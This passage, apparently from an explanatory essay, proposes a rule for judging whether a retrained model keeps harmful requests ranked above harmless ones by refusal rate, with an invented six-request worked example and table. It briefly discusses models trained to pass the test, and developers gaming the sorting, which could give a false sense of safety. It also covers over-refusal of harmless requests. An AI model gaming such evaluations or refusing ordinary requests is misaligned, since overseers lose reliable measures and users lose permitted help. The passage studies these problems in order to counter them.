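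Developers could also train a model to pass the test. *ManagerBench* warns against training on its scenarios, because a high score afterwards could give a false sense of safety. Training on any published list of pairs carries the same risk. Keeping some pairs secret and rewording the rest would help, as it does for other benchmarks. A model can't pass an ordering test by refusing everything, because that produces only ties. But a developer could still teach a model the expected scores for familiar topics without making it better at judging new ones.

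### A narrower rule

These objections don't defeat the criterion, but they do count against applying it to every pair. A more defensible version would have the developer sort pairs of cases into three groups before the intervention:

- pairs that the intervention is meant to change
- pairs that must stay in order
- pairs whose order doesn't matter

The developer would then accept the changed model only if it reached the target rate and kept each pair in the second group in order, with enough distance between the two cases. The pairs in the first group should also have changed as intended. This proposal is based on reasoning, and no one has validated it.

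Sorting thousands of pairs by hand isn't practical, but a developer can grade the cases by severity instead. With 100 requests in five grades of 20, 2,400 pairs are at least two grades apart, and the developer could require these to stay in order. Another 1,600 pairs are one grade apart and 950 are in the same grade, and most of these could go in the third group. The developer would also move a pair out of the second group if the references disagreed about it or if the original model's ordering of it varied between settings.

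Some pairs in the first group should end up tied instead of swapping places. If two harmful requests are identical except for the group of people they target, the model should refuse both equally often. The developer should therefore test whether the gap between the two refusal rates closed, and leave the pair out of any requirement for spread.

In the six-request example, suppose the developer decides that danger to life calls for more caution than trespassing. The original model refuses the question about poisonous gas 30% of the time and the question about the neighbor's shed 40% of the time, so these two should swap places. The order doesn't matter for two other pairs. The bread recipe and the weeds question are both harmless, and people could reasonably disagree about how to order the gas question and the password trick. The remaining 12 pairs must keep their original order.

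The developer also sets limits in advance. The changed model may refuse the recipe at most 10% of the time and must refuse the bomb request at least 95% of the time. The average gap within the 12 protected pairs must stay above 2.0 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 for the original model.

The table adds a fourth invented model, "revised", to the earlier three. The revised model refuses the six requests, in the original order of seriousness, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75, 0.65, 0.92 and 0.98.

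| Requirement | Stricter | Flattened | Reordered | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate of 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits for the recipe and the bomb | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gas question now above shed question | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protected pairs in order | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average gap in protected pairs | 3.0 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Kendall's tau with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

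Only the revised model passes. By tau alone, it would have ranked below both the stricter model, which kept the known mistake, and the flattened model, which hardly distinguishes a request about a recipe from one about a bomb. The reordered model fixed the mistake but also put the weeds question above three requests that deserve more caution.

Requiring every protected pair to stay in order is easy with six invented requests, but in a real test the developer would need to allow a margin for the noise floor. The limits of 10%, 95% and 2.0 are also judgments that depend on what the model is for.

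The sorting is the easiest part to abuse. It has to be done before the developer sees the results, because afterward the developer could claim that every reversal was intended. Even if the sorting is done first, a developer could put nearly all the awkward pairs in the group whose order doesn't matter. Publishing the size of each group and a reason for every intended change would make this easier to notice. An outside evaluator could also choose some of the protected pairs.
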